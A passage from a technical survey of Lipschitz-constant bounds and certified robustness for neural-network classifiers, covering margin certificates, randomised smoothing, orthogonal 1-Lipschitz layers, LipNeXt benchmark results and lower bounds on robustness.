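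Biases do matter in local bounds, which need to hold only for inputs in a stated region. These methods start from the range of possible inputs and calculate a range for each neuron's weighted sum, including its bias. They then pass the range through the activation and on to the next layer. As Luo and colleagues explain, this sorts ReLU neurons into three groups:

- always on, with slope 1
- always off, with slope 0
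- undecided, with a slope that may be 0 or 1

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to neurons that are always off, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the product of the full matrices' norms, but it requires computing new norms for every input.

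A local bound can be much tighter than the product bound. The earlier chain of 20 identity blocks has a product bound of about a million. For inputs within 1 of x = 2, the neuron ReLU(−x) is off in every block. Deleting it leaves only weights of 1, so the local bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. If the region extends below zero, both neurons in every block can be on or off, and the bound returns to about a million.

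Other methods can use the fixed slopes of neurons that are always on, where deletion does not help. For σ(3x) − σ(x) with ReLU and x between 0.5 and 1.5, both slopes are 1, so LiPopt's polynomial becomes the constant 3 − 1 = 2. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses the same information in a layer-by-layer semidefinite method, giving each neuron its own slope limits. On small enough regions, its bounds approach the norm of the exact Jacobian.

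Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues also describe, bounds each entry of the gradient separately. It adds the contributions of the neurons that are always on to the largest possible total from those that may be on or off. This is quick, but it can use different slopes for the same neuron in different entries. For example, if the gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), with slopes s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, the entries are at most 2 and 1 in absolute value. Fast-Lip therefore bounds the gradient's ℓ1 norm by 3, although its true maximum is 2.

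All these methods weaken as the region grows. A larger region leaves more neurons undecided, and once every neuron is undecided, the local bound is no better than a global one. The calculated ranges may also be wider than the true ones, because they ignore relations between neurons. For example, ten layers might each apply the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with biases that keep every neuron on. Each layer doubles the width of the calculated ranges, so after ten layers they are 1,024 times as wide as the input range. But applying the matrix twice doubles the input, so the true ranges are 32 times as wide.

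Exact methods have the same difficulty with large regions. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes the local constant of a ReLU network for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ by mixed-integer programming, using integer variables to record whether each neuron is on or off. With u undecided neurons there may be 2ᵘ patterns to consider, so the method is most practical for small networks or small regions. If no neuron is undecided, the Jacobian is the same throughout the region and a single matrix norm gives the exact constant.

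Kuang and colleagues also cite a method that Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published in October 2026. It combines semidefinite programming with an exponential-time search to get somewhat tighter bounds than semidefinite programming gives alone.

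## From a bound on output movement to a certified radius

To turn a bound on output movement into a certified radius, we need to know how much movement closes the margin.

### The margin certificate

Suppose the scores f(x) have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, with inputs and outputs both in the ℓp norm. Let y be the winning class and j any rival. A perturbation δ changes the difference between their scores by

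(e_y − e_j)·(f(x + δ) − f(x))

where e_y − e_j is the vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the size of this change is at most

‖e_y − e_j‖_q ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) L ‖δ‖_p

At x the winner leads every rival by at least the margin m. It therefore keeps its lead, and the class stays the same, for every perturbation with

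‖δ‖_p < m / (2^(1/q) L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the Euclidean case in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and Luo and colleagues proved the general case using Hölder's inequality. The table shows the result for a classifier with L = 1 and scores of 5, 3 and 1.

| Norm | Factor 2^(1/q) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1 |

The first two scores can tie at 4 if the higher one falls by 1 and the lower one rises by 1. The size of this change is 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, and these are the three radii. The certificate is exact for a classifier that returns its inputs as scores. Two scores may tie at exactly the certified distance, so the inequality has to be strict.

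In Brau and colleagues' earlier-mentioned comparison on one CIFAR-10 image, the standard network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Bounding each difference of scores

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the two scores move in opposite directions. Often they move together. Suppose that the last layer has weight rows w_y and w_j, and that the layers before it have a Lipschitz constant of at most L′. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the change in the difference between the two scores by

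‖w_y − w_j‖ L′ ‖δ‖

For the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), the spectral norm is √18, so the general certificate divides the margin by √2 × √18 × L′ = 6L′. The difference of the rows is (0, 2), so the separate bound divides the margin by only 2L′ and gives a radius three times as large. The shared weight of 3 moves both scores equally, so it cannot change which score is higher. The separate bound is never worse than the general one, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm.

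The class with the smallest radius need not be the runner-up. If the runner-up trails the predicted class by 1 and can gain at most 1 on it per unit of input distance, the radius for that class is 1. Another class that trails by 2 but can gain up to 4 per unit has a radius of only 0.5.

A local Lipschitz constant also works, but only within the region where it holds. If L holds within 0.1 of x and the formula gives 0.3, the certified radius is 0.1.

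Tsuzuku and colleagues measured what makes the certificate loose on a small network for handwritten digits. With ordinary training, their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest gradient they found anywhere. Replacing this global estimate with a local one would have gained only a further factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was a factor of 1.82. The loose upper bound therefore caused almost all the loss. After training that penalised the bound, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

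### The radius from the binomial bound

For a polynomial network, the binomial bound on the output's movement is

B(ε) = Σ ‖T_k‖((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ)

It is not proportional to ε, so we cannot simply divide the margin by a constant. But B rises steadily from zero, so in the Euclidean norm the same argument certifies every ε with √2 B(ε) < m. For a single term of degree k with ‖T_k‖ = 1, solving √2 B(ε) = m gives the radius

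(rᵏ + m/√2)^(1/k) − r

The next table shows the result for k = 4, r = 1 and m = 0.5, along with two estimates proportional to ε.

| Method | Radius | Valid for every perturbation? |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound | 0.0786 | yes |
| Telescoping bound, R = 1.1 | 0.0664 | yes |
| First-order term | 0.0884 | no |

The telescoping radius is valid because a perturbation of 0.0664 keeps the input inside the ball of radius 1.1. Shrinking the ball until it just contains the perturbed inputs raises the telescoping radius to 0.0718, still below the binomial radius.

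A classifier with two scores shows why the first-order estimate is unsafe. Let t = w·x for a vector w of length 1, and let the scores be

1.914 − t⁴/√2 and t⁴/√2

The degree-4 tensor has norm 1, and the margin at x = w is 0.5. When x moves along w, the scores tie at t = 1.0786, so the binomial radius is exact. At t = 1.0884, the second class leads by 0.07.

The binomial radius falls sharply as the input size r grows. With a margin of 0.5, it is 0.303 at r = 0.5 and 0.011 at r = 2. The radius also grows more slowly than the margin. At r = 1, raising the margin from 0.5 to 100, a factor of 200, raises the radius by a factor of only 24, to 1.91.

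When the network has terms of several degrees, there is usually no formula for the radius, but bisection finds it quickly. The program should return the lower end of the final interval, where it has verified the inequality. Adding a linear term of norm 1 to the example lowers the radius from 0.0786 to 0.0653. The curvature certificate works the same way, with a quadratic function of ε in place of B.

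Subtracting scores before taking norms helps here too. The difference between two scores is itself a polynomial, so we can subtract their coefficient tensors, take the norms of the results and drop the factor √2. In the CCP model with ℓ∞, the last matrix C contributes 2‖C‖∞ to the general certificate. Bounding the score difference directly replaces this with the sum of absolute differences between two rows of C, which is never larger.

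### What the choice of norm does

For an input with d entries, ‖δ‖₂ can be as large as √d ‖δ‖∞, so a Euclidean radius ρ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only ρ/√d. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 entries, so √d is about 55.4. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10, therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so this guarantee covers no change that such a file can store. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way would require a Euclidean radius of about 1.74.

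A certified ℓ∞ radius is also a certified Euclidean radius, because no entry of a vector exceeds the vector's Euclidean norm in absolute value. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of 8/255, though a direct Euclidean certificate could usually prove a much larger one.

The loss from conversion does not always reflect the classifier's true sensitivity. For a linear score with equal weights on all pixels, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is √d times smaller than the Euclidean distance. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the two distances are equal, and conversion needlessly shrinks the radius by a factor of √d.

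Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 on handwritten digits for a network trained with their method. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, this rules out every attack on a single pixel for more than half of the test images. Converted to ℓ∞, the radius is 0.036. Kolter and Wong had used the same architecture to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images. That radius converts to a Euclidean radius of 0.1, so each method certifies a much larger radius than the other in its own norm.

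Using ℓ∞ throughout avoids the conversion but can restrict what the network can represent. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers inputs made of d zeros and ones, with simple labels such as whether any entry is 1. Some 1-Lipschitz function separates the two classes with a certified ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. But the paper proves that, for some data of this kind, ordinary layers with ℓ∞ norms of at most 1 cannot certify a radius larger than 1/(2d).

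In a single linear layer, the absolute weights in each row can add up to at most 1, so d equally important inputs get a weight of 1/d each, and switching one of them on changes the score by only 1/d. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues designed SortNet to avoid this limit. Its neurons sort their inputs by size before weighting them, so a neuron can put all its weight on the largest input, whatever its position.

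### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For the Euclidean Lipschitz certificate, these are the images whose correct class outscores every other class by at least √2Lε. One pass through the network gives the radius for an image, so researchers can report the share at many values of ε without running the network again.

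Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of these have a large enough certified radius. An attack then finds adversarial examples for 20 of the other 30, which leaves 10 images that are neither certified nor broken. Certified robust accuracy is therefore 50%, accuracy under attack is 60%, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. A tighter bound may certify some of the 10 remaining images, and a stronger attack may break others.

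Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the same robust accuracy from below and above only if they are measured on the same network, with the same norm and ε. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, reached by a network trained on 300 million generated images. This result has no certificate, so it bounds that network's robust accuracy only from above.

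### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any base model, including one with no finite Lipschitz constant. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, runs the base model on the noisy copies and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the certified radius in 2019 from a theorem about statistical tests. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that the radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound.

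Let p(x) be the probability that the base model returns a given class for x plus noise. Moving x in some direction shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Let z be the noise along that direction, in units of σ, and let b be 1 when the base model returns the class and 0 otherwise. The slope of p in that direction is the average of b·z, divided by σ. Since b is never more than 1 and z is normally distributed, the slope cannot exceed

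1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

However erratic the base model is, averaging over the noise makes its class probabilities Lipschitz.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to p gives a better result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a fixed value of p, the slope of p is largest when b is 1 exactly where z is above some threshold, and it then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the φ factors cancel when the two slopes are multiplied. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every base model.

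If the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, each transformed score moves by at most ε/σ and their difference by at most 2ε/σ. This gives the radius

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the constant applies to each score separately. The table shows the effect of the transformation for two classes and σ = 0.5.

| Probability of the winning class | Radius from p itself | Radius from Φ⁻¹(p) |
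|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.501 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.614 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.625 | 1.545 |

The two methods nearly agree when the vote is close, as Salman and colleagues remark. But they bound the slope of p by √(2/π)/σ, twice the value above. Using that bound would halve the radii in the middle column, and the two methods would no longer nearly agree.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the base model, which may be as fragile as before. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Instead, a program classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses the counts to calculate a lower limit for p_A. This limit is wrong with, say, probability 0.001, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the limit is 0.993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If all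 of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.91, so using a hundred times as many copies makes it only about one and a half times as large.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give 100,000 as a typical number of copies for one image. They also cite proofs that smoothing cannot certify useful ℓ∞ radii much beyond the order of 1/√d, the same factor that appears when converting from Euclidean length.

Smoothing works for large networks. In 2019 Salman and colleagues certified 56% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a Euclidean radius of 127/255, up from a previous best of 49%. They also attacked the smoothed classifiers directly. When the attack estimated the slope from one noisy copy of the input, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base model. Using more copies, up to 128, made it stronger and brought accuracy under attack closer to the certified accuracy.

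### Detecting attacks with the margin

The margin argument also works backwards. Suppose that a perturbation of size at most ε has changed the class from y to j. At the original image y led j by at least the original margin, and at the perturbed image j leads y by at least the new one. The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least the sum of the margins, so

new margin ≤ √2Lε − original margin

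A successful attack within ε must therefore leave a small margin. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use this fact to refuse suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. The original input's margin is unknown but cannot be negative, so refusing every input with a margin below √2Lε catches every successful attack of size less than ε. The detector also refuses clean images with small margins.

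With a known L, this rule is equivalent to the margin certificate, because it rejects exactly the inputs whose certified radius is below ε. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report fewer false alarms with their rule than with SortNet's own certified radii. At ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their rule rejected 58.5% of clean images, while the rule based on SortNet's radii rejected 86%. Since the detection method is equivalent, the gap must come from different constants or test conditions.

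The constant √2 is doubtful for SortNet. The network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, which guarantees only that each score moves by at most ε under a Euclidean perturbation of size ε, so the difference between two scores can move by 2ε. For example, the scores x₁ and −x₁ together are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but their difference moves twice as far as x₁.

Ordinary pretrained classifiers have no useful global L, so the detectors for these estimate a local value. The simpler one attacks the incoming image itself, looking within distance ε for a point z′ where the predicted class has a low margin. It then estimates L from the drop in margin between the image z and z′:

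L′ = (margin at z − margin at z′) / (√2ε)

The detector refuses the image if the two margins add up to at most √2L′ε. Substituting the formula for L′ reduces this test to whether the margin at z′ is zero or negative, that is, whether the detector's own attack makes the predicted class lose its lead. The test is sensible because a successfully attacked image always has a point of another class within ε, namely the original. But an attack's failure to find such a point does not prove that none exists.

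On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector refused all the successful attacks tested at ε = 0.1, along with 29.5% of clean images. At ε = 0.5 it refused 92.7% of clean images. A second detector, which also searches for a nearby point with a high margin, was tested on a pretrained vision transformer for ImageNet. At ε = 0.1 it caught every attack tested and refused 3.6% of clean images. A perturbation of that size is very small, since spreading it evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by less than 0.0003.

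Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe 76.4% of the attacks on the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1 as both refused and formally certified by the simpler detector. An attack counts as certified if L′ is large enough for the attacked image and its clean original. Someone running the detector does not have the original, so they cannot check this. The percentage comes from an experiment in which the researchers had both images, and it is not a guarantee for a new input.

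On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector caught 99.5% of successful standard attacks, but 87.4% of successful attacks that aimed for the largest possible margin in the wrong class.

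## Training for small bounds, and how small they can be

A tighter bound cannot give a network trained in the ordinary way a large certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Brau and colleagues, the standard network's decision boundary lies so close to the image that even an exact certificate would give a tiny radius. Ordinary training teaches the network to classify the training images correctly but does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from them. Because the product bound is loose, the radius it certifies is much smaller still.

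Adding the bound to the training objective makes the network less sensitive and the bound tighter. Kuang and colleagues explain the tightening by noting that most networks have more weights than they need, so some change to the weights can usually lower the product of the norms while barely changing the function. Most certified classifiers go further and hold every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. The product bound is then 1 at any depth, and training only has to enlarge the margins.

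### Keeping a layer's constant at 1

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm gives it a norm of 1, but only vectors along one direction are sure to keep their length. If each of 20 layers shrinks a difference between two inputs to 0.8 of its length, about 1% of that difference reaches the output. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for training such matrices by whether the constraint acts in the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser.

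Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, put it in the loss. They add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

in the Frobenius norm, which is zero only for orthogonal weights. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. In practice there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. Twenty layers of norm 1.01 have a product bound of 1.22, and a certificate that assumed a bound of 1 would overstate the radius.

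A layer can instead compute its weights from an unrestricted matrix θ, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is orthogonal too. Gradient descent can change θ freely, and after training a program can compute W once and store it. But during training, it must compute a matrix inverse or a long series for every layer at every step.

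For a convolution, the Cayley transform acts on the small matrix at each frequency. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the layer has to multiply in frequency space, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse for every input, even after training.

Manifold optimisation starts with an orthogonal W and never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and η is the learning rate, the update is

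W_new = W exp(−ηS), with S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

Since Sᵀ = −S, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. Keeping only the first two terms of the exponential, I − ηS, would lose this orthogonality. For a plane rotation by 0.1 radians, this truncation lengthens every vector by 0.5%, and a hundred such steps lengthen vectors by 64%.

Some 1-Lipschitz layers are not orthogonal. A convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

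x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀDW/‖W‖², where the diagonal matrix D holds slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. SLL, mentioned earlier with curvature penalties, replaces the single number ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each neuron. AOL rescales the columns of an ordinary weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1.

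### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU works badly with norm-1 layers because it discards part of the signal. The absolute value shows the problem. It is 1-Lipschitz, and

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

but the two weight matrices in this formula each have norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, and half the slope is gone. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that adding more layers of this kind does not recover it.

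Anil and colleagues instead proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin, the version with groups of two, replaces a pair (a, b) with its maximum and minimum. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so near almost every input it preserves the length of small changes. A network with MaxMin can also compute the absolute value exactly using two matrices of norm 1. The first matrix sends x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin returns (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

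Some 1-Lipschitz designs can still be expressive with ReLU. For example, a convex potential layer with W = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz networks with such skip connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues add that the case of several outputs remains open.

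### Margin losses

A 1-Lipschitz network may still have tiny margins, so its loss function has to reward large ones. In the Euclidean norm, an image has a certified radius above ε if its margin exceeds √2Lε. The hinge loss penalises the shortfall,

max(0, √2Lε − margin)

where the margin is that of the correct class. The loss becomes zero once the network has certified the right answer.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, needs only a small change. Tsuzuku and colleagues subtracted √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. Prach and Lampert later divided the scores by an adjustable temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

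GloRo, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the best competing score plus √2Lε, so it is the highest score exactly when the margin is too small to certify the prediction. With L = 1 and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the extra class scores 4.41 for ε = 1, which is below the top score of 5, and 5.12 for ε = 1.5, which is above it. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, so a correct but uncertified prediction still raises the loss.

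Later losses enlarge margins more selectively. EMMA adjusts the required margin for each rival class, so that training focuses on the rival whose score is close to the correct class's. The loss for BRONet, a network of orthogonal layers built from reflections, gives less weight to images whose margin is already large.

### LipNeXt and earlier certified networks

*LipNeXt* combines manifold optimisation with the EMMA loss. Its learning rate is around 0.001, so the matrix in each exponential is usually small and the first few terms of the series approximate the exponential accurately enough. The program resets each weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data to stop the remaining errors from building up.

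No such optimiser exists for convolution kernels, so the network moves information across the image by shifting channels. Shifting a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions worked best. Without any shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

The paper justifies shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This is false as stated, because on a circle of three pixels the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all lengths. The theorem does hold for images at least twice as wide as the kernel. Preserving lengths requires shifted copies of the kernel to be perpendicular. If a one-dimensional kernel has more than one nonzero weight, shifting it by the distance between the first and last leaves only those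 two overlapping. Their product is not zero, so the copies are not perpendicular.

LipNeXt's default nonlinearity takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. MaxMin is equivalent to taking the absolute value of half the channels, with a rotation before and after. The choice made little difference to certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255, which was 73.2% with the default and 72.7% with MaxMin.

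The next table gives results on CIFAR-10. "Generated images" means training also used images from a diffusion model. The last three columns are certified robust accuracies for Euclidean perturbations.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
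| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt and BRONet have almost the same clean accuracy, and LipNeXt's advantage in certified accuracy grows with the radius. AOL is still the best of these networks at ε = 108/255, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Its designers attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images reversed it.

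On ImageNet they trained separate models for two radii. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | ε = 36/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
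| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The eight-point improvement at ε = 1 is over a network with about a fortieth of the weights. At ε = 36/255, the two-billion-weight model beats BRONet with generated images by only half a point. Size does help, though, since quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

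Randomised smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues reached 56% in 2019 at a radius of 127/255. Neither of the largest LipNeXt models can exceed 41.2% at that radius, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius ε grows. LipNeXt's certificates, however, need only one pass through the network and do not depend on random samples.

More training data steadily improves certified robust accuracy, but large gains take far more data. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%. At that rate, a gain of 20% takes sixteen times as much data. Generating images is an easy way to get more data. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt model with 256 million weights from 73.2% to 79.2% at ε = 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at ε = 108/255.

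### Sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues kept the plain product bound and changed the activation. Each neuron has two outputs, cos x and sin x. Their slopes are −sin x and cos x, and since sin²x + cos²x = 1, a small change in x moves the pair by the same distance. No neuron can go dead, because the two slopes are never both zero.

This activation also makes biases unnecessary, since

sin(x + b) = sin b cos x + cos b sin x

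A shifted wave is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine outputs, so the shift becomes part of the weights and the matrix norm can account for it. In the earlier example of waves that cancel, the product bound stayed at 100 although the true constant was 0. When sin x + sin(x + π) is written as a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, both weights are zero, so the bound is also zero. Each neuron also has a trainable scale, which lets training search for the best rescaling between layers.

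Training minimises the loss plus μ times the product bound. The program periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to its target, so the penalty increases whenever the bound exceeds the target.

Kuang and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits. In classification, they compared training loss at ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. The sine-cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven looser limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At a limit of 100, the sine-cosine network's loss was 2.5 times smaller than that of Sandwich, a layer design based on LipSDP. But every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit, and they report no certified accuracies.

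A looser limit can give a lower loss but a smaller radius. The best loss at the limit of 100 was 8.4 × 10⁻⁹. A single image with that loss has a margin of about 19, and dividing by √2 × 100 gives a radius of about 0.13. The best loss at the limit of 10 was higher, 3.05 × 10⁻⁴, but it corresponds to a radius of roughly 0.6.

The advantage is clearer for autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Here each network had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. The table gives the average squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths, for three sizes of the compressed code. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best linear method.

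| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| CPL and SLL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| ReLU with the same penalty | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Sine and cosine | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

The elaborate layers were at best slightly better than PCA, while the sine-cosine network had 12% to 24% less error than PCA at all five sizes tested. The same penalty did not help the ReLU network, so the improvement is due to the sine-cosine activation.

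### Lower bounds for fitting random labels

A model that fits many points with few weights may have to be steep somewhere, however it is trained. Bubeck and colleagues studied this with what they call generic data, which are n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a random label of 1 or −1. Opposite labels differ by 2 and any two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so every function that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

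Some functions come close to this minimum. In high dimensions, the random points are very likely all at least 1 apart unless n is enormous, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can fit them. A two-layer ReLU network can do nearly as well with one neuron per point. The neuron 10 ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other data point. No two of these neurons are active at the same point on the sphere, so the network's Lipschitz constant there is at most 10.

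Fitting n data points in d dimensions, without also keeping the Lipschitz constant small, takes far fewer neurons, about n/d. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that networks with fewer neurons are less robust, and that with h neurons the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/h). For the smallest network that can fit the data, this lower bound would be of order √d. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 random points and measured the largest gradient at 1,000 other points. The largest gradient stayed roughly the same as d grew when the network had one neuron per data point, but grew in proportion to √d when it had 10n/d neurons.

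For the product bound, they proved the inequality in networks without biases. If a is the vector of output weights and W the matrix of input weights, then for a 1-Lipschitz activation some data sets of this kind force

‖a‖ ‖W‖ ≥ √(n/h)

whatever the training method. Their paper notes that standard arguments extend this to almost all such data sets.

They also proved a lower bound for polynomial activations of degree p. With high probability, every network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant on the unit ball of at least

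c √(n/dᵖ⁻¹)

where c depends only on p. The proof uses the coefficient tensor. Take a single power tᵖ without biases, so that the network is T(x, …, x) for one tensor T. Let Ω be the tensor with entries Σ yᵢxᵢ ⋯ xᵢ, which adds up p-fold products of each data point's coordinates, with the labels yᵢ as signs. Multiplying T and Ω entry by entry and adding up the results gives Σ yᵢf(xᵢ). This equals n, because each f(xᵢ) equals yᵢ.

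For two d × d matrices, such a sum is at most d times the product of their spectral norms. For tensors of degree p the factor is dᵖ⁻¹, so

n ≤ dᵖ⁻¹ ‖T‖ ‖Ω‖

Because the labels are random, the terms of Ω largely cancel, and ‖Ω‖ is only of order √(n/dᵖ⁻¹) when n is at least dᵖ⁻¹. Solving for ‖T‖ gives the lower bound. The network is 0 at the origin and reaches ‖T‖ in absolute value at some unit vector, so its Lipschitz constant is at least ‖T‖.

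When the activation has terms of several degrees, at least one of them must contribute a fixed share of the n, so the tensor of that degree has a large norm. Terms of other degrees can partly cancel it, as in the Chebyshev polynomials, but only by a factor that depends on p. The printed proof leaves out this factor, which the constant c can absorb. The result also limits how small the binomial bound can be, because that bound contains the tensor norms.

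Suppose n = 60,000 and d = 784, as for the MNIST digits, but with random points and labels. The bound is √(n/d), or about 8.7, in degree 2, and √(n/d²), or about 0.31, in degree 3, which is below the trivial minimum of 1. The bound stops being a constraint at higher degree because the polynomial has many more coefficients. For quadratic activations, Bubeck and colleagues have a stronger bound, of order √(nd)/h. With 100 neurons this is about 69, ignoring the unknown constant, compared with 24 for the conjectured √(n/h).

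### What later work proved

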